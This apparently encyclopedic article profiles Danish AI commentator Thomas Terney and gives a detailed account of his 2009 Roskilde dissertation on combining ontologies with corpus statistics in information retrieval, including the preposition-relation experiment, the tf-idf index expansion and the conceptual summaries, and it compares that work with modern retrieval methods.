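# Thomas Terney: Danish AI researcher, author and speaker

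## Who is Thomas Terney?

Thomas Terney is a Danish commentator, author and speaker on artificial intelligence who reportedly holds a PhD in the field. This is most likely a doctorate in computer science from Roskilde University in Denmark, for which a Thomas Vestskov Terney presented a dissertation on search technology in August 2009. The name, country and field match, but no available source states that the two are the same person.

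### Roskilde University

By 2006 Terney was doing research at Roskilde's Department of Computer Science. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Disambiguation of Semantic Relations* (Lassen and Terney, 2006) describes experiments in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive rules from examples. The programs had to work out how two concepts in a phrase are connected. Lassen and Terney hoped this work would extend existing methods for searching documents by their content. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on language technology and is the only one on the author page *Thomas Vestskov Terney* in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computers and language. The archive covers only that field, so Terney may have published elsewhere.

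Terney's dissertation followed three years later. *The Combined Usage of Ontologies and Corpus Statistics in Information Retrieval* (Terney, 2009) combines knowledge of what words mean with word counts to help a computer find documents. Terney wrote the computer science thesis at the Department of Communication, Business and Information Technologies, and the university issued it as number 126 in its series of computer science research reports. The title page is dated August 2009, but the series website gives the publication date as 1 January 2010.

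Terney's PhD work was part of ONTOQUERY, a Danish research project on search by meaning. Terney took from the project a method for turning running text into a list of concepts, and ways of measuring how similar two concepts are. "A PhD in AI" is a defensible short description of the degree, though the title page does not name AI as its subject. Writing down knowledge in a form that a program can use is one of the oldest branches of AI, and one chapter of the dissertation reports a machine learning experiment.

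### After the doctorate

Web and news searches for Terney's name found no source for work in technology or business after 2009, the move into speaking and media commentary, any book, or a current role. They also found no dated public statement by Terney on AI's risks or its effects on work or society. The searches did not cover library catalogues or company registers, which might fill some of these gaps. Searches for the name tend to return other Nordic AI speakers called Thomas, whose books and opinions could be mistaken for Terney's.

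### What the degree was in

Information retrieval is the task of finding the documents in a collection that answer a user's query. Web search engines do this, as do programs that search a hospital's journals or a company's manuals. Terney divides the task into three processes. In indexing, the program makes a compact description of each document, and of the query when it arrives. It then matches the query's description against the documents' descriptions. Finally, it presents the result, usually as a ranked list.

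The simplest index is a list of words, each with the documents that contain it. When a user types "hormone", the program returns the documents listed under that word. It misses a page about insulin that never uses the word "hormone", although insulin is a hormone. Terney uses this example to show that keyword search relies on the words in a text being a good enough stand-in for its meaning.

Another of Terney's examples shows the opposite problem, a search that returns too many results. A company called Kids Arts sold a toy set of dough, an oven and kitchen utensils. According to Terney, it was almost impossible to find the set in any online shop by entering "kids arts dough oven" into the search engines of the day. "Kids Arts" here is a company name and has little to do with children's art, the oven is a toy, and the dough is a modelling material that a shop might also list as clay or plasticine.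 A program that compares strings of letters can't make these distinctions, so it returns many pages that contain the four words, and the right page doesn't help the user if it is far down the list.

Terney acknowledged that the assumption behind keyword search caused no difficulty in many cases, as the popularity of Google, Yahoo and MSN Live showed. The dissertation deals with the remaining cases and treats search by meaning as a supplement to keywords as much as a replacement for them.

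#### How a search engine scores a page

The dissertation's background chapters cover the standard retrieval models, which handle the hormone example differently. In the Boolean model, a query is a logical expression that a document either satisfies or does not. A user can find all the right pages by typing "hormone OR insulin OR thymosin", but only if they already know the names of all the hormones, in which case they may have little need to search.

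The vector space model replaces the yes or no with a score. Each distinct word in the collection gets its own dimension, and a document becomes a list of numbers, one for each word, that record how much weight the word carries in it. The query becomes a list of the same kind. A common way to compare the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + … + dₙqₙ) / (length of d × length of q)

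Here dᵢ is the weight of word i in the document and qᵢ is its weight in the query. The query "hormone" has only one weight above zero, in the dimension for that word. A page that mentions insulin but never uses the word "hormone" has a zero in that dimension, so every product in the sum is zero. The page therefore scores zero, the same as a page on football. Better weights cannot fix this, because the model treats any two different words as unrelated.

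The probabilistic model ranks documents by the estimated chance that the user will find them relevant. In its basic forms it relies on the same words, so it has the same problem. Terney adds a fourth model, based on fuzzy sets, because it offers an easy way to bring knowledge of meaning into the search. Membership of a fuzzy set is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, rather than all or nothing. A page on insulin could then belong to the set of pages about hormones to a degree of, say, 0.8, and appear in the results below pages that use the word "hormone". Setting that degree requires knowledge of how the concepts are related.

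#### Ontologies

In computer science, an ontology is a structured description of concepts and how they are related. Its core is usually a hierarchy from the general to the specific, in which insulin and thymosin, for example, are both kinds of hormone. One of the resources Terney uses is WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning and arranged in such a hierarchy.

With such a hierarchy, the program can repair the failed search. It finds "hormone" in the ontology and adds the concepts linked below it to the query, which makes the page on insulin match. Treating every added concept as equal to the original would make the results drift away from what the user wanted, so Terney wants the program to take account of how similar the concepts are. RAM, the working memory of a computer, is closer in meaning to "memory" than "computer components" is, so a search for "memory" should favour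 pages about RAM over pages about components in general.

An ontology can also help earlier, while the program is building the index. "Fast memory" and "high speed RAM" share no words, but a reader who knows computers takes them to mean much the same thing. If the index records the concepts behind the phrases, a query for one phrase will find documents that use the other.

A plain hierarchy of single words is not enough for phrases like these, so the dissertation uses a formal language called ONTOLOG, in which simple concepts combine into compound ones. "Dietary treatment", for instance, becomes treatment[CHR: dietary], where CHR stands for "characterised by". The part in brackets narrows the concept outside them, so the program can place dietary treatment beneath treatment without anyone having entered the phrase in advance. CHR is a semantic relation, a way two concepts are connected in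 meaning. Location is another, as in "thrombosis in the heart", where "in" links the blood clot to its location.

Terney notes that many languages and tasks have few ontologies, and that nobody can build one that captures every concept and relation people can express. A search engine that relied on an ontology alone would fail whenever a document or query contained something missing from it. Keywords avoid this problem because a program can index a word without any information about it. This is Terney's main reason for wanting to combine ontologies with keywords.

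#### Corpus statistics

Terney uses "corpus statistics", the other half of the thesis title, broadly to mean counts and other statistical descriptions of the words or concepts in a document collection. The simplest such statistic is how often a word occurs, which is useful because words differ greatly in how well they distinguish one document from another. Terney illustrates this with an idea from Hans Peter Luhn, an early researcher on automatic indexing at IBM. Very common words such as "the" occur everywhere and so don't distinguish documents, while very rare words are of little use for describing what a text is about. The words that best distinguish documents fall between these extremes.

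Counts give a program information about a particular collection that a general ontology leaves out. Nearly every document in a diabetes clinic's files may mention insulin, so searching for the word does little to narrow the results. In a newspaper archive, the same search returns a small group of articles. An ontology that records only that insulin is a kind of hormone gives the program no reason to treat the two collections differently.

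Statistics can also give some evidence about meaning, because words that appear in similar contexts often have related meanings. If "insulin" and "thymosin" tend to occur near the same words, a program can infer that they are alike without consulting an ontology. It is harder to infer how they are alike. Doctors write about insulin, diabetes and syringes in the same sentences, although only insulin is a hormone.

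Terney wrote that statistical analysis simply cannot capture the knowledge of the world in an ontology. That was reasonable for the counting methods the dissertation discusses, but it no longer holds for statistical methods in general. Language models trained on large amounts of text can now identify insulin as a hormone, and explain why, without a hand-built ontology.

#### The research question

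The dissertation asks: "How can corpus statistics be combined with ontological knowledge in information retrieval?" Terney split this into four smaller questions that roughly follow a search from beginning to end:

- how statistics can improve the analysis that turns a text into concepts;
- how to combine statistics and an ontology in measuring the similarity of two concepts;
- how to weight a term by both its frequency and its place in the ontology;
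- how to use both kinds of knowledge when presenting the results.

Each question has its own chapter. The last of these chapters proposes "conceptual summaries", which would give the user an overview of the concepts in a set of results.

Terney openly acknowledged that the dissertation had a limited aim. It offered separate improvements that a developer could add to an existing keyword-based or concept-based search system. No single model of ontology-based search dominated the field in 2009, and Terney did not try to supply one. Because the question was so broad, Terney aimed to point out directions worth pursuing rather than cover every possible solution.

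## What did the thesis find about reading relations between words?

The Danish preposition *af* can mean "by" or "of". *Behandling af læge* is treatment by a physician, while *behandling af børn* is treatment of children. The two phrases have the same form, but the physician gives the treatment and the children receive it. Readers understand this without thinking about it, and the fifth chapter of the dissertation is about how a program that indexes documents by meaning might work it out.

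Keyword search engines mostly ignored prepositions because they are so common. Terney argues that a search by meaning loses information if it does the same. Suppose a user searches for "treatment of cancer". One text is about the strong effect of nutrition on cancer, and another is about weight loss as a result of cancer. Both mention cancer, but only the first concerns something that acts on the disease, as treatment does, so it should rank higher.

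### From noun phrases to concepts

The ONTOQUERY project aimed to give phrases with the same meaning the same index entry, which its researchers called a descriptor. "Lack of vitamin D", "vitamin D deficiency" and "deficiency with respect to vitamin D" should all become lack[WRT: vitamin D], where WRT stands for "with respect to". The company Scan·Jour A/S funded Terney's doctorate under a government programme for industrial PhDs.

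Terney uses "thrombosis in the heart" to show what the program has to recover. Grammatically, the phrase is two noun phrases joined by a preposition, with "thrombosis" and "heart" as their main nouns, or heads. In terms of meaning, it consists of a disease, a location and a body part, which are combined in the descriptor thrombosis[LOC: heart], where LOC stands for location.

The program finds the noun phrases in a sentence and looks up their heads in a lexicon that links words to concepts. Even this step can go wrong, because "pupil" may mean a student or the centre of an eye. Adjectives are fairly easy to handle. The project's rule of thumb turned "tall man" into man[CHR: tall] and "chemical engineer" into engineer[WRT: chemistry].

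Prepositions are harder because each has so many uses. One option is to write treatment[REL: children], which records that the two concepts are connected without specifying how. Another is to list every relation that the preposition can express. The program can also use the ontology to rule out impossible readings. *Af* sometimes links a part to a whole, as in "the side of the head", but not in "decomposition of material", because a process is not part of a material. Several readings may remain, and Terney wanted the program to choose the most likely one.

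### The experiment

Terney and Tine Lassen, who was also at Roskilde, had published the experiment in two papers in 2006. The dissertation chapter is largely a version of those papers. Terney writes that the collaborators shared all joint work equally.

Lassen and Terney hypothesized that the kinds of things on either side of a preposition indicate the relation between them. If a disease comes before "in" and a body part comes after it, "in" very probably expresses location. If the second noun refers to time, as in "plague in the Middle Ages", "in" probably expresses time. To test this, they needed phrases in which someone had already marked the right relation.

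They used articles on nutrition from the Danish National Encyclopedia. The corpus had about 18,500 words and yielded 952 excerpts, each with two noun phrases joined by a preposition. Dorte Haltrup Hansen of the University of Copenhagen extracted the excerpts and made a first round of annotations. Lassen alone made the final choice of relation for each excerpt, according to Lassen's later Roskilde dissertation, *Uncovering Prepositional Senses* (2010).

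The annotation used 12 relations, and their frequencies in the corpus were very uneven:

| Relation | Meaning | Excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to | a loose "about" | 360 |
| Patient | what an act or process affects | 241 |
| Location | place or position | 147 |
| Characteristic | a property of something | 84 |
| Time | date or duration | 33 |
| Source | origin or point of departure | 31 |
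| By means of | instrument | 20 |
| Caused by | cause | 12 |
| Comprising | what something contains | 10 |
| Destination | where a movement ends | 6 |
| Causes | effect | 5 |
| Agent | who performs an act | 3 |

"Patient" is used here in its linguistic sense, so in "changes in the metabolism", the metabolism is the patient. The excerpts contained 15 different prepositions, but *af* and *i* ("in") made up more than half of the cases, and three prepositions occurred only once.

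Each head also needed a concept. Lassen and Terney took these from SIMPLE, a set of dictionaries of word meanings for twelve European languages, including Danish. The dictionaries share a core ontology of 151 general types, such as disease, food, human and body part. Because the Danish dictionary contained only a fraction of the nouns in the corpus, Lassen and Terney labelled every head with the most specific core type that fitted it, partly by automatic lookup and partly by hand. For example, SIMPLE classes thrombosis as a cardiovascular disease, a subtype of disease, so they gave it the core type "disease".

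These coarse labels lose detail, but they make the examples easier to learn from. The first nouns in the excerpts included 443 different words, 324 of which appeared in that position only once. A program can learn little from a word that appears once. The same nouns fell under 74 concepts, so the program could apply what it learned from an excerpt about thrombosis to one about another disease.

The program could therefore use up to five facts about an excerpt to predict the relation: the preposition, the two head nouns in their dictionary form, and the two concepts. Lassen and Terney tried two learning methods. A support vector machine maps the examples to points in a mathematical space where it can draw clear boundaries between the classes. It tends to be accurate, but people can't easily read the result. JRip produces a list of if-then rules that people can read easily.

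Lassen and Terney tested each method on phrases it had not been trained on. They divided the excerpts into ten parts, trained the method on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

### The results

The figures below are percentages of excerpts for which the program chose the same relation as the annotator. Terney calls this measure precision, which in information retrieval usually means the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

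| Information used | JRip | Support vector machine | Projected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 68.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Concepts | 74.4 | 77.0 | 61.8 |
| Nouns | 66.8 | 73.3 | – |
| Nouns and preposition | 72.3 | 83.4 | – |
| Concepts and nouns | 74.7 | 81.7 | – |
| Concepts and preposition | 82.6 | 86.6 | – |
| All three | 84.0 | 88.3 | – |

The simplest baseline, giving every excerpt the most common relation, is right 37.8% of the time. The dissertation's text gives this relation as "patient", but its chart shows that it was "with respect to", as Lassen and Terney had stated in 2006.

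The "projected classifier" is a stronger baseline. It works like a lookup table, giving each input the relation that most often went with that input before. If a disease followed by a human usually meant the patient relation, it labels every such pair "patient". When the input was only the preposition, neither learning method could do much better, because all that can be learned from a single word is its most common use. When the input was the two concepts, the support vector machine beat the lookup table by 15 percentage points. A lookup table has no entry for a new pair, and 197 of the 332 different pairs of concepts occurred only once in the corpus.

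The figures support Terney's conclusion that the hypothesis was right. A program given only the two general concepts, without the preposition or the nouns themselves, chose the same relation as the annotator in 77% of cases. Using the concepts and the preposition together gave significantly better results than using either alone.

The evidence that an ontology is needed is weaker. A support vector machine that used the preposition and the plain nouns, without concepts, reached 83.4%. Replacing the nouns with concepts raised this to 86.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Terney acknowledges that the data set was too small to show that concepts mattered more than the other information, though the results suggested they did.

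### A rule at work

Given only the concepts, JRip learned a list of 22 rules, which the program tries in order. One rule assigns the relation "location" if the second head is a body part. For "thrombosis in the heart", none of the earlier rules fits a disease followed by a body part, so the program applies this one and correctly gives "location".

The same rule mislabels "iron absorption from the intestine". The intestine is a body part, so the program again labels the relation "location", but the annotated relation is "source". By Lassen's count, the rule applied to 106 excerpts and was wrong for 35 of them. When JRip could also use the preposition, it produced a narrower rule that assigns location if the preposition is *i* and the second head is a body part. That rule applied to 65 excerpts and was right for all of them. A separate rule assigned *fra* ("from") to source and was wrong in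 3 of 30 cases.

Some of the rules deserve less trust. Ten of the 22 concept-only rules together covered no more than 34 excerpts. They classified all of these correctly, but Terney warns that such rules may only fit accidents of the data. A default rule assigned the relation "with respect to" to every excerpt the other rules missed, which was almost half of the corpus.

The support vector machine was more accurate, but Terney thought a short list of rules might be the better choice for a working search engine, since it is faster and easier to build in.

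### How far the result holds

Terney called the approach preliminary. All the texts were about nutrition and came from one encyclopedia, in which experts write for general readers. One person assigned the labels, so the experiment could show only that a program can learn that person's reading of the phrases. Terney thought that more annotators would probably not change the outcome much, but did not test this. The iron example gives some reason for doubt, because Lassen later suggested that "location" might be the better label.

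The overall percentages also don't show how poorly the program did on rare relations. Lassen's dissertation breaks the experiment's results down by relation, with slightly lower figures for JRip (81.4% instead of 82.6% with concepts and preposition). JRip correctly identified none of the 24 examples of the four rarest relations, including agent, as in "treatment by a physician". The high score came from the common relations, especially the vague "with respect to", which Terney suggested dividing into finer types.

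The experiment tested the labelling of phrases that people had already picked out and partly labelled by hand. It did not measure whether searches improved. A search engine would have to find the phrases and choose the concepts itself, and its mistakes in those steps would carry over into the relations it assigned.

Terney wrote that the participants knew of no earlier research on predicting relations from general knowledge about the concepts involved. This claim needs some qualification, because O'Hara and Wiebe's *Preposition Semantic Classification via Penn Treebank and FrameNet* (2003) had already used general categories from WordNet to classify English prepositions. In one test with a single classifier for all prepositions, adding the categories raised accuracy from 81.3% to 85.8%. O'Hara and Wiebe predicted different roles, however, and their work does not affect Terney's claim to be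 first with such a study in Danish.

Lassen later tested the method on general Danish, using 2,925 sentences, 14 prepositions and 26 relations. The better of two rule learners got between 53% and 60% right from the preposition and the concepts, depending on how Lassen coded the concepts. The preposition alone gave about 45%. This test was harder because there were more than twice as many relations to choose from, so the change of texts doesn't fully explain the drop from the 2009 chapter's scores of over 80%. Concepts still helped, which supports the idea behind the chapter, but its scores were a poor guide to how the method would do on ordinary text.

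### Relation extraction now

Researchers now call this kind of task relation extraction, and usually express the result as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Victor Hugo, born in, Besançon). *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, 2025) examined 104 models published between 2019 and 2024. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most of the teams behind these 104 models took a network already trained on large amounts of text and trained it further on labelled examples. Some of the systems choose a relation from a list, as Terney's did, while others read a passage and write out the triples directly.

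Large language models can do the task without this extra training. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes how they can extract relations from written instructions and a few examples. For "thrombosis in the heart", a user could list the 12 relations, show the model some labelled phrases and ask which relation fits. The user wouldn't have to label 952 excerpts or assign each noun a type from SIMPLE first.

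Information about the nouns is still useful, however. Ringwald and colleagues found 32 models that received explicit information about the things to be connected, often including their types. They also found that about 80% of the data sets were for English. Terney had deliberately worked in Danish because resources such as ontologies were much easier to find for English.

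## How did the thesis combine word counts with knowledge of meaning?

The preposition experiment covered the analysis of text. The dissertation's other proposals for combining corpus statistics with an ontology concern similarity, term weighting and the presentation of results, and they assume that a program has already identified the concepts in a text. Terney did not test his proposals on similarity and indexing, and he reported only preliminary trials of his ideas for presenting results.

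### How similar are two concepts?

To return pages on insulin in a search for "hormone", a program needs a number for how similar the two concepts are. The simplest way to get one from an ontology is to count the links on the shortest path between them. But concepts that are one link apart aren't all equally similar. In WordNet, "pony" is one link below "horse" and "zoology" is one link below "biology", yet Terney notes that most people would say horses and ponies are more alike than biology and zoology.

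Some researchers had corrected for this by treating links deep in the hierarchy as shorter. Philip Resnik used word counts instead. He measured the similarity of two concepts by the most informative concept that covers both, counting a concept as more informative the less often it occurs in text. For example, trout and salmon are both salmonids and both food fish. "Salmonid" is the rarer concept, so it determines their similarity.

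Two words are distributionally similar if they appear in the same contexts. For example, "car" and "bus" are both objects of verbs such as "drive" and "park". Donald Hindle applied this idea to news stories in 1990 and found sensible pairs such as "street" and "road". The method also paired "higher" with "lower", and "radio" with "IRNA", the Iranian news agency, because words can fit the same sentences without meaning the same thing.

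Terney wanted to combine the two kinds of similarity because each can supply something the other lacks. In an ontology, Iraq is no closer to war than Sweden is, and it would make little sense to link Iraq to war by hand. But in a collection of texts on recent history, that link could help a search for "war". Associations also vary between collections, so "oil" may be associated with OPEC in texts on foreign policy and with beaches and tankers in texts on the environment.

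An ontology can in turn help separate useful patterns from noise. In one set of results, "shipment" was distributionally similar to "sale", "contract" and "election". Sales and contracts are both kinds of agreement, so these two links support each other. The link to "election" has no such support, so it is more likely to be an accident.

The dissertation proposes three ways to combine the measures. The direct approach multiplies them:

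combined similarity = (ontology similarity)^α × (distributional similarity)^β

The exponents α and β control how much each measure counts. With β at zero, only the ontology matters. The product can combine any two measures, but if a pair's similarity in the ontology is zero, the product is zero too, however much context the pair shares. A weighted average, which Terney mentions as an alternative, avoids this problem.

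The density-based approach also uses neighbouring concepts. Suppose chemicals and pollution often appear together in a collection, but pesticides rarely appear. The direct approach would find little distributional evidence linking pesticides to pollution. The density-based approach compares every concept near "pesticide", including "chemical", with every concept near "pollution", and averages the results. Evidence about common concepts can then help with rare ones, although a large neighbourhood may obscure a strong link with many irrelevant pairs.

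The weighted-link approach changes the distances inside the ontology. In Terney's example, "agreement" is the parent of "settlement", which occurs 100 times, and "conspiracy", which occurs 50 times. "Agreement" has a count of 200, which is 50 uses of its own plus the counts of its two children. A measure that compares only these totals puts "settlement" closer to "agreement". But if all 50 uses of "agreement" itself occur together with "conspiracy", the two words are more closely connected in the texts, so the weighted-link approach would shorten the link between them before looking for the shortest path.

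Much depends on what counts as context. Words that occur near each other, such as "doctor" and "nurse", tend to share a topic, while words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "tumor" and "tumour", tend to be near-synonyms. Terney suggested that the weighted-link approach might work best with evidence from similar surroundings, but the "agreement" example relies on words occurring together. The chapter doesn't choose between the two and contains no experiment, so it gives no evidence that any of the combinations works better than the measures it combines.

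### Adding related terms to the index

A search engine can use these similarities to expand a query. Terney tries this on the sentence "I made her duck", which shares no words with "she cooked me drake". Adding WordNet's synonyms and immediate specialisations for the noun and verb makes the two sentences match, but it also turns a four-word query into 60 terms, most of them names for species of duck. In the seventh chapter, which is his work alone, Terney proposes expanding the index instead.

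The proposal changes how the vector space model weights terms. A common choice of weight is tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

tf-idf = (f / f_max) × log(N / n)

Here f is the number of times the term occurs in the document, and f_max is the count for the document's most frequent term. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the term. The weight rises with the term's frequency in the document and falls as more documents contain it. A term found in every document gets a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero.

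Terney replaces the count f with a generalised frequency that includes related terms:

f′ᵢ = sim(t₁, tᵢ) × f₁ + sim(t₂, tᵢ) × f₂ + … + sim(tₘ, tᵢ) × fₘ

Each term in the vocabulary contributes its own count, multiplied by its similarity to term i. The document count n also changes, because a document that lacks term i adds a fraction equal to the similarity between term i and the closest term it contains.

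The worked example uses a small piece of WordNet. The top level has the synonyms "vehicle", "motor vehicle" and "automotive vehicle". The next level has "truck" and the synonyms "car", "auto" and "automobile". "Car" has "coupe" and the synonyms "jeep" and "offroader" below it. Synonyms have a similarity of 1, a concept one step down has a similarity of 0.5, and everything else has a similarity of 0.

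One of the three documents in the example contains "car" 19 times, "automobile" 11 times, "auto" 3 times, "coupe" and "truck" 4 times each, and "motor vehicle" once. It never uses the word "vehicle". The generalised frequencies are:

car: 19 + 11 + 3 + (0.5 × 4) = 35

vehicle: 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 19 + 11 + 3) = 19.5

For "vehicle", this document counts fully towards n because it contains a synonym. Another document contains the word itself, and the third has "car" but no word for vehicles in general, so it counts as half. That makes n 2.5 out of 3. Using logarithms to base 2, the weights come out as follows:

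| Term | Count | Generalised frequency | Ordinary tf-idf | Generalised tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coupe | 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| car | 19 | 35 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| vehicle | 0 | 19.5 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

A search for "vehicle" can now find the document. "Car" now has nearly nine times the weight of "coupe", up from nearly five times, because the other words for cars now count towards "car".

One drawback is that "car", "auto" and "automobile" all get a frequency of 35, although the document uses "car" most often. Terney therefore adds a second version that keeps the ordinary weights separate from those contributed by related terms. It multiplies the related-term weights by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds them to the ordinary weights. At λ = 0 the system is an ordinary keyword search. Ignoring the scaling, λ = 0.5 would give "car" a frequency of 27, "automobile" 23 and "auto" 19, which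 again ranks the words by how often the document uses them.

The chapter's calculations contain some slips. The formula divides by the largest ordinary count, which is 19, but the example divides by the largest generalised frequency, 35. The table for the second version gives "car" a contribution of 14 from related terms, but the formula gives 16. The generalised frequencies for one of the other documents don't follow from its word counts. These errors don't undermine the idea, but it exists only as a small example on paper.

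Terney argued that a developer could add the method to an existing search engine by changing only the term weighting, which is a practical advantage. He also claimed in the chapter that only index expansion can take account of how well the added terms distinguish documents. This is overstated, because a word added to a query is already matched against document weights that include its inverse document frequency. Index expansion does add a combined count for a general concept such as "vehicle", even in documents that never use that word.

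Terney cites earlier studies that give some reason to expect a benefit. In these studies, adding synonyms and narrower terms to queries helped users find more of the relevant documents with only a slight loss of precision. But Ellen Voorhees found that expanding queries could make results worse, partly because programs chose the wrong sense of a word, a risk the new model would share.

It also has no good way to store semantic relations. If a document mentions a blue car and a television in the kitchen, the index records the concepts but not which object is blue and which is in the kitchen. The model therefore can't make full use of the relations that the preposition experiment was meant to recover.

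### Summaries made of concepts

The eighth chapter, joint work with Troels Andreasen and Henrik Bulskov of Roskilde, develops the conceptual summaries, which are short lists of concepts from the ontology. If the texts mention poodles, Alsatians, golden retrievers and bulldogs, the summary should just be "dog".

Both of the chapter's methods start with a list of the concepts found in the texts and the part of the ontology above them. Connectivity clustering finds the most specific concepts that each cover at least two concepts on the list. It replaces the covered concepts with these more general ones and repeats until the list is short enough. The similarity-based method merges only the most similar concepts in each round, replacing them with the most specific concept that covers them.

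Terney illustrates the methods with a passage about grease and stains, which explains that water can't displace oil from a surface without the help of a surface-active agent. The passage has 17 nouns, which correspond to 12 WordNet concepts. Connectivity clustering reduces these to eight in one round, but it does so partly by merging "case", "system" and "dirt" into "abstraction". The similarity-based method starts more gently by merging "grease" into "oil" and "water" into "liquid". When each list is down to five concepts, they look like this:

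- **Connectivity clustering:** abstraction, natural phenomenon, substance, surface-active agent, surface
- **Similarity-based method:** case, system, dirt, physical entity, oil

A user could not tell from either list that the passage is about removing grease, although "dirt" and "oil" are useful hints. Further rounds make both lists more general until only "entity" is left.

A single odd concept can also make a summary too general to be useful. The concepts "cost", "bribe", "price" and "fee" all fall under "cost". If "politics" replaces "bribe", the most specific concept that covers all four is "relation". The chapter addresses this by scoring possible labels on how much of the group they cover and how close they are to its members. "Cost" then scores well again because it covers three of the four.

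Corpus statistics play only a small part here, and basic connectivity clustering uses none. Other versions count how many of the listed concepts a general concept covers, and Terney suggests that word frequencies could refine this. The trials used texts from SemCor, a collection in which people had already marked the WordNet sense of each word, so the program didn't have to work out the senses. The chapter gives examples instead of statistics, and no users judged whether the summaries helped.

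### The need for a common test

In the final chapter, Terney called for a shared test bed for ontology-based search, with common documents, queries and judgments of which results are relevant. The model was the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups compare their search systems on the same tasks. Terney thought the job was too large for any one group. A shared test could show which searches benefit from an ontology, and how well the similarity measures work when a program assigns a word the wrong sense.

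Simplifying the methods could also help. A measure with many adjustable settings may fit its test data by chance, and even when it works, it is hard to tell which part is responsible. Terney acknowledged that this would apply to the dissertation's own similarity measures.

Bulskov, whose full name is Henrik Bulskov Styltsvig, had gone further in testing in an earlier ONTOQUERY dissertation, *Ontology-based Information Retrieval* (Styltsvig, 2006). It proposed a similarity measure that counts the concepts two terms share above them in the ontology, giving some relations more weight than others. Colleagues at Roskilde rated the similarity of 30 pairs of nouns, and the measure's scores correlated with their ratings at about 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For ten pairs of compound concepts, such as "scary forest" and "scary graveyard", the correlation was 0.87, but this is less impressive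 than it looks because Styltsvig had adjusted the weights to fit the same ten pairs.

Styltsvig also listed how closely older measures matched a well-known set of human ratings of word pairs. A measure by Jiang and Conrath, which combines the structure of an ontology with word frequencies, had the highest correlation, 0.85. This gives some support to combining the two, though a measure that agrees with people about pairs of words may not find the right documents. Styltsvig built a prototype search system using WordNet and SemCor, but concluded that only further empirical studies could show whether the methods improved real searches. For further work, Styltsvig suggested adding corpus statistics to the new measure, which is close to the question Terney took up.

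### Where the combination stands now

Terney also suggested that a search system could learn similarities from users' feedback by stretching or shrinking distances in the ontology. Search engines now learn similarity, but usually without an ontology. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns queries and passages into lists of numbers, and training moves queries closer to the passages that answer them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how language models use search to find material for their answers, and reports that dense retrieval dominates such systems.

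Keyword search is still used alongside dense retrieval. Dense retrieval can match a paraphrase, while keywords are often safer for names, product codes and other rare terms. Tang and colleagues call a hybrid of the two "a robust default". Its designers usually run tests to decide how much weight to give each part, which λ sets in Terney's index. Index expansion is also still used, in a different form. A language model can write questions that a document might answer and add them to the document before indexing.

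Systems that summarise whole collections have a similar aim to the conceptual summaries. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes programs that turn a collection into a network of connected facts, divide the network into groups and summarise each one. A language model can then use these summaries to answer broad questions about the collection, without piecing together scattered passages.

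Ontologies now have a more specialised role. Tang and colleagues report that business systems increasingly use them to restrict the types of facts and relations a program can record. *OA-RAG* (2026) combines a language model with formal reasoning over an ontology, and reports strong results on questions about three large ontologies. For search in general, Tang and colleagues argue that added structure is worthwhile only if it supplies information that learned similarity can't, and that this gets harder with each new model. People also still have to write ontologies by hand and revise them as a field changes.
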